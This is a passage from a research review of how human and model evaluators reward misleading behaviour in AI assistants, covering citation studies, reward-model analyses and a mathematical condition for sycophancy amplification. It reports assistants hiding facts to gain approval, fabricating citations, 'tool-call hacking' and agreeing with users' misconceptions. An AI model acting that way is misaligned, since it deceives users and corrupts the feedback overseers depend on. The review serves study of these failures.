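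They therefore simulated the outcome of each purchase and showed it to the evaluator before asking for feedback. The assistant trained on this feedback admitted that none of the televisions had 8K resolution, and both utility and satisfaction rose. This supports the idea that the evaluator's lack of information caused much of the problem, since the assistant had the relevant facts in both cases. The result also answers part of the objection to Wen's experiment, because the assistant trained without simulated outcomes could have told the truth and still learned not to.

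The main results come from simulated customers, but Liang and colleagues also ran an online study with real participants, whose utility and satisfaction were higher with hindsight training. They measured utility, satisfaction and regret, which are useful but don't show how often people miss a given error.

### Human studies of error detection

Two 2026 studies examine human judgment more directly, though neither compares a model before and after preference training. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) asked people to judge whether AI answers were correct, with 25 participants in each condition and a $0.25 bonus for each correct judgment. Participants accepted more answers when they saw the model's reasoning or an explanation it wrote afterwards. An argument can therefore raise approval even when people have a financial reason to be careful, which is consistent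 with the results of the reading task.

The study measures false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, rather than the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that people accept. If people accept 70% of answers whether or not they are right, the false positive rate is 70%, but false trust is 50% when half the answers are wrong and 10% when a tenth are. A more accurate model can therefore reduce false trust even if its remaining errors are just as hard to detect.

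In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether people notice when someone changes their feedback. Participants compared texts, had some of their choices secretly swapped, and failed to notice 91% of the swaps. This suggests that many raters don't have firm reasons for their preferences, or at least don't remember them well enough to recognize that a choice isn't their own.

Wu also corrupted the labels used to train small reward models. Between a sixth and a third of the labels had to be wrong before the reward signal fell by half, but accuracy on the usual test with pairs of answers barely changed. With half of the labels corrupted, best-of-N selection did no better than picking answers at random, while the reward model's scores kept rising. This is a different problem from the one in Wen's experiment, where the policy exploited consistent weaknesses in the reward, but in both cases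 a developer who looked only at the reward would have seen steady improvement.

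## Citations that do not support the claim, and how evaluators judge them

Invented evidence was hard to catch in Wen's reading task because evaluators had three minutes to search a long passage. A citation should make checking easier by telling readers where to look, but only if they look. If people accept a claim as soon as they see it has a source, a model can win their approval by citing unrelated pages. Three studies of votes on cited answers reached different conclusions about how much this happens, and only one clearly separated the effect of citations from the effect of length.

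### Votes on answers with web sources

Search Arena is a version of Chatbot Arena for models that search the web before answering. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes on 13 models over seven weeks in the spring of 2025. They treat the votes as personal preferences, not as verdicts on correctness. Three experts who judged 100 of the comparisons agreed with the user 68% of the time, not counting ties.

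To assess the citations, the team sampled about 100 conversations for each of eight types of request, such as factual lookup and recommendation. They downloaded more than 20,000 cited pages and excluded conversations whose pages they couldn't retrieve, which left 780. A Gemini model then split each answer into claims, matched each claim with the page cited for it, and labeled the page as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. Human experts checked some of these labels.

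Miroyan and colleagues looked at examples of "irrelevant" citations and found made-up connections, loosely related sources, and claims that differed only slightly from what the page said. A user could easily miss these slight differences even after opening the page.

The team added the number of citations of each type to a Bradley-Terry regression, in the same way as Chatbot Arena's style control. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, while contradicting ones had no significant effect. The features are normalized differences between the two answers, so a coefficient describes a lead of one unit on that scale (probably one standard deviation), not one extra citation. For two answers that are otherwise evenly matched, a one-unit lead in irrelevant citations gives a win probability of

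$$\sigma(0.27) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.27}} \approx 56.7\%$$

and the same lead in supporting citations gives 57.2%. Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users don't distinguish between the two.

That conclusion is too strong for the data. With 780 conversations, each coefficient probably has a standard error of about 0.07 or more. The positive effect of irrelevant citations is much larger than this error, but the sample is too small to rule out a difference of 0.1 or even 0.2 between the two coefficients. The coefficients also have different units, so similar values don't mean that one irrelevant citation has as much effect as one supporting citation.

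Length is a bigger problem, with a coefficient of 0.334 in a separate regression, larger than that of either type of citation. Longer answers make more claims, so they tend to have more citations of both types. A user who simply liked longer answers would produce positive coefficients for both without checking any sources. The team's description of the attribution regression mentions only the three citation counts. The team also fit a regression that controlled for length, citation count and type of source together, but reported only the adjusted model scores from it. It is therefore unclear how much of the 0.27 would remain among answers of equal length.

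With the number of citations held constant, users slightly favoured answers that cited technical sites, community blogs and social media, and slightly disfavoured those that cited Wikipedia. The team suggests that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question or too old for news. Users can see a site's name without opening the link, so these preferences don't show that anyone read the pages.

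A better test of whether citations themselves win votes would show people the same answers with and without citations. The team's closest comparison was in the ordinary Chatbot Arena, where they switched off inline citations and matched a Gemini model with web search against the same model without it. Users showed no overall preference (143 votes for search, 156 against and 245 ties), though they favoured the search version for factual lookups. The team did not run the same comparison with citations visible, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of citations.

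### Votes by researchers

Experts seem to be more discriminating. In *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 102 researchers compared two models' answers to questions about scientific literature. Each had published at least two peer-reviewed papers and completed an hour of training. Both models received the same 30 passages from papers, so neither could win by finding better sources. The team also controlled for part of the style before anyone voted by telling the models to write plain text and having another model remove any leftover formatting.

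For 3,000 of the more than 20,000 votes, OpenAI's o4-mini labelled each citation as supporting, irrelevant or contradicting. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.155, while irrelevant and contradicting citations, grouped together, had a coefficient of −0.154. In an otherwise even comparison, a response with a one-unit lead in supporting citations therefore has a 53.9% chance of winning, and a response with a one-unit lead in irrelevant or contradicting citations has a 46.2% chance. The total number of citations had little effect, with a coefficient of 0.039, compared with 0.209 in Search Arena.

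Zhao and colleagues don't mention length in this regression either, but the omission is less serious here. A preference for longer answers would push both coefficients up, so it can't explain why the one for faulty citations is negative. A better reason for caution is that they grouped irrelevant citations with contradicting ones. The researchers judging the answers may have penalized only the contradicting ones, in which case the contrast with Search Arena would be smaller than it appears.

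The negative coefficient also doesn't prove that the researchers opened the papers. Someone who knows a field can recognize a misreported finding from memory. And a model that misreads a paper may write a worse answer in other ways, so it could lose the vote even if nobody noticed the citation error.

Length had a coefficient of 0.141 in SciArena, compared with about 0.25 in Chatbot Arena, 0.27 in Vision Arena (for questions about images) and 0.33 in Search Arena. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that SciArena's votes are less biased toward length. That is plausible, but the type of question matters too, since the coefficient in Search Arena was only 0.156 for factual lookups. The scale may also matter, because if SciArena's answers are more uniform in length, one unit corresponds to fewer extra words and should have a smaller effect.

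### Citations and length in the same regression

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) controlled for length directly in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*. They reanalysed 12,249 SciArena votes, leaving out ties and answers without citations. They also used 169 comparisons from ResearchQA, a smaller dataset in which annotators with PhD-level training compared answers from two models. Annotators in both datasets could consult the cited sources.

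Their regression includes the number of citations, their diversity, the length of the answer and its unique content, meaning the share of its content that the other answer doesn't cover. Diversity is the Shannon entropy

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source $i$. Four citations to four different papers give $H = 2$, while four citations to the same paper give $H = 0$.

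The team ran the same analysis on the choices of four language models acting as judges. The table gives the estimated change in win rate on SciArena, in percentage points, when an answer's lead in a feature grows by one standard deviation. An asterisk marks effects that were not statistically significant.

| | People | Llama | Gemma | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation diversity | +1.8 | +7.5 | +5.2 | +6.2 | +7.0 |
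| Number of citations | −3.5 | −2.1 | +1.4* | −0.4* | −12.8 |
| Length | −1.2* | +10.1 | +11.1 | +9.4 | 0.0* |
| Unique content | +4.2 | +11.3 | +13.5 | +18.0 | +9.2 |

People preferred more diverse citations but fewer of them. The preference for fewer may mostly reflect a dislike of repetition and clutter rather than of sources, because an answer can add citations without changing their diversity by repeating the sources it already has. For example, an answer that cites four papers three times each has the same diversity, measured by entropy, as one that cites them once each, but three times as many citations.

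These results come largely from the same votes that Zhao and colleagues analysed, yet the coefficient for citation count has changed sign and the effect of length has disappeared. The two teams selected votes differently, but the added covariates are a likely reason. In Zhao's analysis, a one-unit lead in length added about 3.5 percentage points, but extra length had no detectable effect once the regression included unique content. The apparent preference for longer answers may have been partly a preference for answers that said more.

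In ResearchQA, the team could also count mismatches, which are citation numbers with no entry in the reference list or entries with no citation in the text. With length in the regression, a one-standard-deviation lead in mismatches lowered an answer's win rate by 10.1 points (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 17.0). Greater diversity raised the win rate by 11.7 points and more citations lowered it by 6.5, as in SciArena. Greater length raised it by 21.4 points here, so expert annotators don't always ignore length.

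Evaluators can see a mismatch between a claim and its citation on the page, but Hou and colleagues didn't measure whether the cited sources supported the claims. The two studies that did measure this don't report a regression that also includes length, so no one has yet shown how people treat unsupportive citations when answers are equally long.

### Language models as judges

Developers often use language models instead of people to compare answers, but Hou's model judges behaved differently from people. On SciArena, three of the four strongly favoured longer answers. The exception was Skywork, the only one trained as a reward model. Skywork had by far the strongest aversion to additional citations, so a judge without a length bias can still have strong preferences about other features. On ResearchQA, none of the judges penalized mismatches the way people did.

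Because these judges couldn't open the sources, the team tested whether the judges detected errors in the reference lists. The team took one answer from each ResearchQA pair and changed its reference list but not its text. The two versions differ only in a few details of the references, so length is almost perfectly controlled.

Replacing publication years or shuffling the words in titles reduced the judges' preference for the altered answer by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Swapping the web addresses, so that each title had the wrong link, reduced it by only 2.0 to 4.0 points, and the change was significant for only two judges. Swapped links are arguably the closest of these errors to a misleading citation, because each title and address still looks normal and only the pairing is wrong.

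The judges also reacted more strongly to incorrect past years than to future years, although a paper cannot come from the future. They were clearly sensitive to the reference list, but not in the way one would expect from a reader checking whether the references are genuine. Hou and colleagues leave open how much, if at all, the judges considered validity. They recommend giving judges access to the sources, which might help.

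More capable judges don't necessarily agree with experts. On a benchmark that Zhao and colleagues built from SciArena votes, the best model tested, OpenAI's o3, picked the expert's choice 65.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Disagreement doesn't show that the judge was wrong, but a policy trained on its choices would learn noticeably different preferences from the experts'.

### Expertise, effort and what readers can see

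The simplest explanation for the difference between Search Arena and SciArena is that researchers know more about the subject and are used to checking references. The stakes could also matter, since an irrelevant link in a restaurant recommendation does little harm, while a researcher who repeats a false claim about a paper may have to correct it in public.

Citations are also harder to check on the open web, where a page may be long and the relevant sentence, if there is one, could be anywhere on it. SciArena's models worked from short passages of academic papers, and the voters already knew some of the literature. Mismatched references are even easier to detect, because the reader only has to compare the text with the reference list. Across the three studies, people penalized faults that were easy to see and were least consistent about faults that required opening a source.

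One result from Search Arena fits this explanation. The number of citations had its largest effect on requests for analysis and no significant effect on requests for guidance, such as help with debugging. A user can test a suggested fix but has no such test for an analysis, and so may rely more on signs of credibility. But none of the studies varied expertise, time or stakes, so all of these explanations are untested. The teams also used different models and categories to label citations, which could explain part of the disagreement.

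### From preferences to trained models

Votes can show how much a policy could gain from unsupportive citations, but not what it would learn to do. Even a small preference in the votes could have a large effect, because optimization magnifies it. If a reward model learned the Search Arena coefficients exactly, the best policy at λ = 0.1 would make an answer with a one-unit lead in irrelevant citations $e^{0.27/0.1} \approx 15$ times as likely as an otherwise equal answer. For supporting citations, the factor would be about 18. Training on this reward would therefore strongly encourage adding citations but do very little to encourage checking them.

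Training on preferences over cited answers is an established practice. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) notes that OpenAI's WebGPT already used such human preferences as a reward. But a real reward model might not learn the preference for irrelevant citations, and citing well might be easier for a real policy than citing badly. A convincing experiment would train a search model on votes like those from Search Arena, hold length fixed and check the citations before and after training. No one seems to have published such an experiment, though work on search models moves quickly and one may exist.

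The nearest substitute compares released models at successive stages of training. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, asked models 900 questions about law, medicine and other research fields, then checked their citations against databases and with a language model that could search the web. The main sample is three families of open models, each with a base version, a version fine-tuned on example answers, a version trained on preferences with DPO, and a final release. The models answered from memory, so a bad citation in this study usually refers to a work that doesn't exist, rather than a real page that fails to support the claim.

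For questions about real but obscure works, the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% in the final ones. Most of the rise came with fine-tuning on examples, before any preference training. Across all the questions, the odds of a fabrication were about 10 times those of the base models after fine-tuning, and about 17 times both after preference training with DPO and in the final release. The intervals for the fine-tuning and DPO figures overlap widely, so it is uncertain whether preference training increased fabrication further. The base models also rarely cited anything, which kept their rate low.

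Naboulsi then varied the prompt. When asked for citations, the trained models fabricated at least one citation in about 74% of answers, compared with 34% under a neutral prompt. A prompt that asked for an equally long answer without mentioning sources gave about 45%. The 28-point difference between the citation prompt and the length prompt therefore reflects the request for citations rather than length. Without a later correction to the checking procedure, the difference is about 13 points. Part of the difference arises because answers with more citations have more chances to include a false one.

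To see whether a careless evaluator would reward this behaviour, Naboulsi trained a simple classifier on surface features of citations, such as their number and format. It scored the final model's answer above the base model's in 86% of pairs from a family not in its training data. But the classifier was apparently trained on which answers came from trained models, not on anyone's preferences. The result therefore shows that the families share a citation style, but not how much an evaluator would value it.

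Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven. A model that has learned to follow instructions may invent citations when asked for them if it has no real ones. Telling this apart from an effect of the reward would require changing the reward during training.

Other researchers do change the reward, mainly to improve how search models use evidence. In *Proof-of-Use*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that models rewarded only for correct answers and properly formatted searches can learn to search without using the results, which they call tool-call hacking. When this happens, changing the content of the search results doesn't change the model's reasoning or answer.

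One remedy from Ma and colleagues is to give the model a reward of +1 at each step where it declares whether the results were useful and, if it calls them useful, cites valid identifiers for them. Otherwise the reward is −1. The model could earn this reward by citing an irrelevant result, since the rule checks only that the result exists and that the declaration is consistent. So when the model calls a result useful, Ma and colleagues also degrade that result and reward the model for becoming less confident that it is useful. A further reward depends on whether the final answer agrees with the cited evidence.

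A language model can also judge the citations. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of research agents, lists citation quality among the criteria that such judges can score. In *Chaining the Evidence* (2026), a judge checks each answer against a list of requirements that include factual grounding, and the model earns a bonus for the share it meets. The model receives the bonus only if its final answer is correct, so good-looking citations can't compensate for a wrong answer. This safeguard depends on questions with short answers that are easy to verify, but fewer than a fifth of the requests in Search Arena were factual lookups.

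## Agreement with the user in preference data and reward models

Agreement with the user is easier to separate from length than citations are, because answers with more citations tend to be longer. An answer can agree in a few words, such as "Yes, you're right", while a correction usually has to explain what is wrong. If people and reward models simply favoured longer answers, they would tend to choose corrections, so a preference for length would not easily explain a consistent preference for false agreement.

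An answer that agrees with a user's mistake can also be the same length as one that corrects it. Suppose a user writes that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. One answer is "Yes, that's right. Cracking your knuckles wears down the cartilage, which gradually leads to arthritis." The other is "No, that's a myth. The sound comes from gas in the joint, not from damage." Both have 15 words in two sentences, with no formatting and a confident tone. Only the second is correct, but controlling for length and style would not affect a vote between them.

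Agreement can come with praise and elaboration that make it longer than a correction, so studies need to compare answers of similar length. Existing studies do this only partly.

### Definition and hard cases

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) uses the word sycophancy for a model seeking human approval in unwanted ways. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) describes it more concretely as a tendency to match a user's stated or implied beliefs, often at the expense of truth. Neither definition makes clear when agreement becomes a fault, since a model that agrees with a correct claim is just being accurate.

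In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) count agreement as sycophantic only when the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance. They label each claim as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, unverifiable, or based on religion or values. Unverifiable claims are among the hardest. A model can't check whether a user's boss shouted at them and should normally take their word for it, but it shouldn't do the same for a user who believes a large group of people is conspiring against them.

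Some cases lie in between. In one example, a user whom five doctors have declared healthy concludes that the doctors are incompetent or hiding something. One reply calls the user an expert on their own body and recommends a symptom log and a doctor who listens. That is reasonable advice for someone with an undiagnosed illness, but it leaves the user's explanation largely unchallenged. Bhattacharjee and colleagues class the reply as borderline.

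A model can also agree with a user implicitly. When a user asks how vaccines cause autism, one reply mentions "various theories" and describes the science as still debated. A better reply states that the scientific consensus rejects the link. Length barely distinguishes the two replies, which have 42 and 39 words respectively. The sycophantic reply is also the more hesitant one here, so controlling for confident tone wouldn't remove the problem.

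### Matching the user's beliefs in Anthropic's data

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested five AI assistants from 2023 and found sycophancy in all of them. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user asked whether it was sure. To find out whether human preferences could be a cause, the team then analysed 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers chose the better of two answers.

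GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 24 features. Two of these were agreement with what the user had stated and with what the user had implied, and the team combined them when reporting the results. Others concerned content (truthful, relevant, informative, logically sound, rigorous, better supported) or manner (authoritative, persuasive, empathetic, friendly, polite, funny, well written, structured). Each feature counted as 1 if the first answer had more of it, −1 if the second had more, and 0 if they were equal. The team then used a Bayesian version of the kind of regression behind Chatbot Arena's style control to estimate the effect of each feature with the others held fixed. The regression predicted 71.3% of choices in data it hadn't seen, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same dataset.

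The regression has no feature for length in words or tokens. The closest is conciseness, which the team defined as using fewer unnecessary words and staying on topic. By this definition, a 300-word answer can be more concise than a 100-word one. Rigour and informativeness probably capture some of what longer answers offer, so the regression controls for length partially and indirectly. Part of the advantage of agreeing answers in HH-RLHF may still come from length if they were usually longer, and the regression may understate their advantage if they were usually shorter.

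No feature changed the probability of winning by more than about six percentage points, from 50% to 56%. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, although an authoritative tone had a larger effect in some versions of the analysis. Truthful answers also had an advantage. In the pair about knuckles, the first answer better matches the user's belief and the second is more truthful. If the two coefficients were about equal, the regression would predict an even split. The regression therefore doesn't show that people prefer a false agreement to a true correction.

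The feature is also broader than sycophancy because it covers the user's preferences as well as their beliefs. For example, a vegetarian recipe for a user who mentioned being vegetarian would count as a match. Holding truthfulness fixed doesn't remove such cases, and people have good reason to prefer these answers.

### Optimization against the Claude 2 preference model

Sharma and colleagues next optimized responses against the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2, which Anthropic calls a preference model. It had learned partly from the data in the regression and partly from AI judgments of harmlessness. The team measured three kinds of sycophancy:

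- **Feedback:** how much more positive the model is about a text when the user likes it than when the user dislikes it.
- **Answers:** how much the model's accuracy changes when the user suggests an answer.
- **Mimicry:** how often the model repeats a user's mistake about who wrote a famous poem, although it can name the poet when asked.

For best-of-N sampling, they drew up to 32 responses from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful. They also tracked the three measures during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2 and during the training of an earlier model, which used a different reward model.

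| | Feedback | Answers | Mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N, Claude 2 preference model | No decrease reported | Decreased | Decreased |
| Reinforcement learning, Claude 2 | Increased | No increase reported | Increased |
| Reinforcement learning, earlier model | Increased | Increased | No clear trend |

The mixed results suggest that the reward model rewarded several qualities at once, some of which worked against sycophancy. But it was less effective at reducing sycophancy than it could have been. When the team added a request for truthful answers to the start of the text the reward model scored, best-of-N consistently chose less sycophantic responses. The answer and mimicry scores depend on correctness, so they are reasonably independent of response length.

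Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, and Sharma and colleagues infer that earlier training contributed. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three benchmarks to compare saved versions of three families of open models from each stage of training. After fine-tuning on example answers, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. On a benchmark where the user disputes a correct answer, preference training raised the rate at which OLMo 3 gave way from 60.5% to 63.8%, but lowered Tülu 3's from 50.9% to 45.1%.

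Yang and colleagues also scored the training data with a direction in each model's internal activations that separates agreeing from disagreeing answers. In all three families, the chosen answers in the preference data scored higher on average than the rejected ones. The data contained some preference for agreement, but training on them didn't reliably make the models more sycophantic. The models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters. Much of their fine-tuning text also came from larger models that had already undergone preference training, so human preferences may have influenced the models indirectly in a way this comparison misses.

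### Convincing agreement against correction

The third part of the study by Sharma and colleagues comes closest to a direct test. They collected 266 misconceptions, about half from existing sources and the rest written by GPT-4 and checked by a member of the team. They sorted these into eight difficulty levels by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true. Claude 2 put that probability below 1% for 76% of the misconceptions, so most of them were hard only relative to the others.

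In each test, a user states a misconception and asks for a comment. The sycophantic response is a paragraph that argues for the misconception. The team compared it with two kinds of truthful response:

| Truthful response | How often the preference model chose the sycophantic one |
|---|---|
| Short denial, such as "I don't think that's right." | 95% |
| Paragraph explaining the error, hardest misconceptions | 45% |

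The 95% figure is weak evidence of a preference for agreement. The denials were five to seven words long and gave no explanation, so the sycophantic paragraph was longer, more detailed and apparently more helpful. A reward model that scored responses only by length would have produced the same result.

The 45% figure is more informative because both responses are paragraphs. However, the team didn't match their lengths, and the sycophantic response was the best of 4,096 attempts according to a related reward model. The team describes no such selection for the corrections. If that reward model favoured length, the selection would also have made the sycophantic paragraphs longer. The comparison therefore tests the preference model against carefully chosen arguments, which is a harder test than typical responses would be.

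The hardest level has only about 33 misconceptions, so the 45% has a standard error of roughly nine points. Some of these misconceptions are also debatable, such as the claim that vegan diets can prevent chronic disease, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a few of the statements may be true. Because they defined difficulty by how plausible Claude 2 found a statement, any true ones would tend to fall in the hardest levels and inflate the apparent preference for falsehood there.

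Crowdworkers without internet access also compared the sycophantic paragraphs with the full corrections, five to each pair. They tended to prefer the corrections, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. (The study shows the human rates only in a graph.) This fits the view that people choose false agreement mainly when they can't recognize the error.

The crowdworkers did not hold the misconceptions themselves, and users may be more receptive to agreement with their own beliefs. Batista and Griffiths cite an experiment by Rathje and colleagues in which people who talked to a sycophantic model rated its answers higher in quality and were more willing to use it again. The crowdworker results may therefore understate real users' preference for agreement.

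The team also ran best-of-N on a model prompted to be sycophantic. For the hardest misconceptions, the response that the preference model chose from 4,096 samples was still sycophantic in about 75% of cases. A perfect judge, which would choose a truthful response whenever one existed, would have chosen a sycophantic one in about 25%. For about half of these misconceptions, then, a truthful response was available but the preference model chose a sycophantic one. The few truthful responses were at a disadvantage because they had to outscore the best of thousands of deceptive ones.

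### Preferences when the user is right or wrong

The regression doesn't distinguish agreement with a correct user from agreement with a mistaken one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues made this distinction in three datasets: HH-RLHF, votes by real users on Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, which contains choices by annotators in five countries. A Gemini model identified the claims in each conversation, judged their validity and scored both answers from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). It then flagged answers that failed to challenge a claim that needed correction. The study therefore treats a language model's judgment as ground truth. On 299 test items, Gemini agreed with a majority of human annotators 92% of the time, and all its errors were false alarms.

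The table compares the preferred answer with the other one. The gap is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable. The last column gives the corresponding gap for the flag alone.

| | More agreeable | Tied | Less agreeable | Gap | Gap in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +2.3 |
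| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +2.0 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +0.1 |

People preferred the more agreeable answer somewhat more often than the less agreeable one, but ties were the most common result in every dataset. Two other graders also found the same tendency in every dataset. The near-zero result for Community Alignment is encouraging, though three members of the team helped create that dataset.

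Much of the preference occurred where agreement was appropriate. These are the gaps for some combinations of validity and subject, in percentage points:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
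| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, people strongly favoured agreement with valid claims but only slightly favoured agreement with invalid moral claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these data weaken the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter. Chatbot Arena fits this conclusion less well because its largest gap in the table is for invalid moral and interpersonal claims, where agreement is least appropriate. Voters there may have been judging answers about their own disputes, and they were more likely than people in the other datasets to signal that they didn't want to hear disagreement.

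Community Alignment is also only partly reassuring, because among annotators in the United States the gap was +10.1 for invalid factual claims and only +3.4 for valid ones. The +10.1 figure is rather uncertain, since it comes from 375 comparisons that represent about 125 separate choices.

Preferring agreement can cause a problem even when the user is right. Most reward models have to judge whether a claim is valid from the text alone. If they often can't, they may learn that agreement is good in general, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out. In Chatbot Arena, when only one of the two answers wrongly contradicted the user, that answer lost about 74% of the time (it lost in 6.3% of all pairs and won in 2.2%). Training on these votes could therefore teach a reward model that can't tell who is right to give disagreement lower scores.

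### Advice without a right answer

Personal advice often contains no claim to mark as true or false. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) define sycophancy in such cases as excessive protection of the user's "face", the self-image a person wants to maintain. In one of their examples, a user asks whether it was wrong to leave bags of trash on a tree branch in a park without bins. GPT-4o praised the user's intention to clean up, while the most popular human reply was that visitors should take their trash home. Across eight models, 76% of answers to advice questions offered emotional validation, compared with 22% of human answers.

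Cheng and colleagues also compared preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 advice questions in existing preference data. The preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem or to suggest only indirect action, such as coping strategies. The answers therefore differed mostly in how they expressed their advice, and much less in the advice itself. In a later version covering four datasets, preferred answers were significantly more sycophantic in all four, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the differences as small.

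Length is a more plausible explanation here than for factual agreement, because reassurance and hedging make responses longer. Kindness is another plausible explanation, since good advice sometimes includes emotional validation. These results are consistent with a weak preference for flattery but can't establish one.

### The strength of the preference for false agreement

The gaps in inappropriate agreement look negligible, at no more than 2.3 points. But they depend on how often the two answers differ as well as on which one people choose when they do. In HH-RLHF, only the preferred answer had the flag in 8.8% of pairs, and only the rejected answer had it in 6.4%. When exactly one answer agreed inappropriately, the probability that people chose it was therefore

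$$\frac{8.8}{8.8 + 6.4} \approx 58\%$$

The same calculation gives 55% for Chatbot Arena and 50% for Community Alignment. In the Bradley-Terry model, the earlier figure and these two correspond to reward leads of about 0.32, 0.21 and zero. The first two percentages are close to 56%, the highest for any feature in Sharma's regression, although the regression holds other features fixed and this calculation doesn't.

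False agreement seems to have a slight advantage in two of the three datasets and none in the third. The true advantage could be larger, because grading errors tend to pull such figures toward 50%, and different graders agreed on the flag for only 71% to 78% of answers. The advantage could also be smaller, because nobody adjusted these comparisons for length or general writing quality. The preference is probably stronger when the error is hard to recognize or the user doesn't want to hear about it. The effect of a lead of 0.2 or 0.3 on training depends on how strongly training optimizes the reward and on how agreement is distributed among the policy's own answers.

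Preference data may also do little to discourage sycophancy because people often have no better answer to choose. In a large sample from Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, the main grader flagged 42% of answers for inappropriate agreement, and it usually flagged both answers in a pair or neither. These figures imply that in roughly a third of pairs both answers failed to challenge the user when they should have, so those pairs gave a reward model no example of people preferring a correction.

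## When optimization increases agreement: a mathematical condition and its test

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives an exact condition for when optimization makes a policy agree more often with mistaken users, and tests a simpler version of it on open reward models. The condition doesn't distinguish between reasons for a high reward, which may include length, so estimating how much of the effect would remain under length control requires further analysis.

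### The covariance condition

Shapira and colleagues consider prompts in which the user's stance is false. Let $A = 1$ if a response endorses that stance and $A = 0$ if it doesn't. Every endorsement on these prompts is an error, so more agreement means lower true quality.

The best policy under the KL-penalized objective multiplies the starting probability of each response by $w = \exp(r/\lambda)$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. (The paper writes β for $1/\lambda$.) The new agreement rate is therefore $\mathbb{E}[Aw]/\mathbb{E}[w]$, where the averages are over the starting policy's responses. Subtracting the old rate gives

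$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[A] - \mathbb{E}[A] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[Aw] - \mathbb{E}[A]\,\mathbb{E}[w]}{\mathbb{E}[w]} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A, w)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

The denominator is always positive, so agreement grows exactly when its covariance with the weight $w$ is positive across the starting policy's responses. The same formula applies to any other measurable behavior, such as citing sources or hedging.

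Let $m_1$ be the average weight of the agreeing responses and $m_0$ that of the others. Optimization multiplies the odds of agreement by $m_1/m_0$. Suppose a prompt has two equally likely responses, one agreeing and one correcting, and the agreeing one scores 0.5 higher. The odds of agreement grow by a factor of $e^{0.5/\lambda}$, which raises its probability from 50% to 62% at λ = 1 and to 88% at λ = 0.25.

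The starting rate also matters. For a policy that agrees only 1% of the time, with the same reward gap, the formula gives a new rate of about 7% at λ = 0.25 and over 99% at λ = 0.05. Shapira and colleagues infer that a policy confident enough to ignore the user's opinion is effectively safe from this amplification, but that holds only when optimization is moderate.

When optimization is weak, $w$ is close to $1 + r/\lambda$, and the condition becomes much simpler. The change in agreement is then about $\mathrm{Cov}(A, r)/\lambda$. If the policy agrees with probability $p$, this covariance is

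$$\mathrm{Cov}(A, r) = p\,(1-p)\,\big(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{correct}}\big)$$

so the direction depends only on which group has the higher average reward.

Best-of-N selection follows a similar rule. If $U$ is the share of the starting policy's responses that score no higher than a given response, selection changes the agreement rate by $N\,\mathrm{Cov}(A, U^{N-1})$. This change depends only on how the reward ranks the responses. With N = 2, agreement rises if a random agreeing response outscores a random correction more than half the time.

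### Rare responses with very high rewards

Under strong optimization, average reward can wrongly predict whether agreement will increase. The weight $\exp(r/\lambda)$ grows so quickly with reward that a few high-reward responses can outweigh all the others. Shapira and colleagues show this with a case in which every agreeing response has a reward of 1, while most corrections have a reward of 0 and a few have a much higher reward. The table illustrates this case with invented numbers, where 1% of corrections score 5 and agreement starts at 50%. The last column swaps the two groups.

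| λ | Agreement when 1% of corrections score 5 | Agreement when 1% of agreeing responses score 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 52% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 97% |

In the middle column, agreeing responses have a higher average reward (1 against 0.05), and weak optimization favors them. But stronger optimization favors the rare excellent corrections and nearly eliminates agreement.

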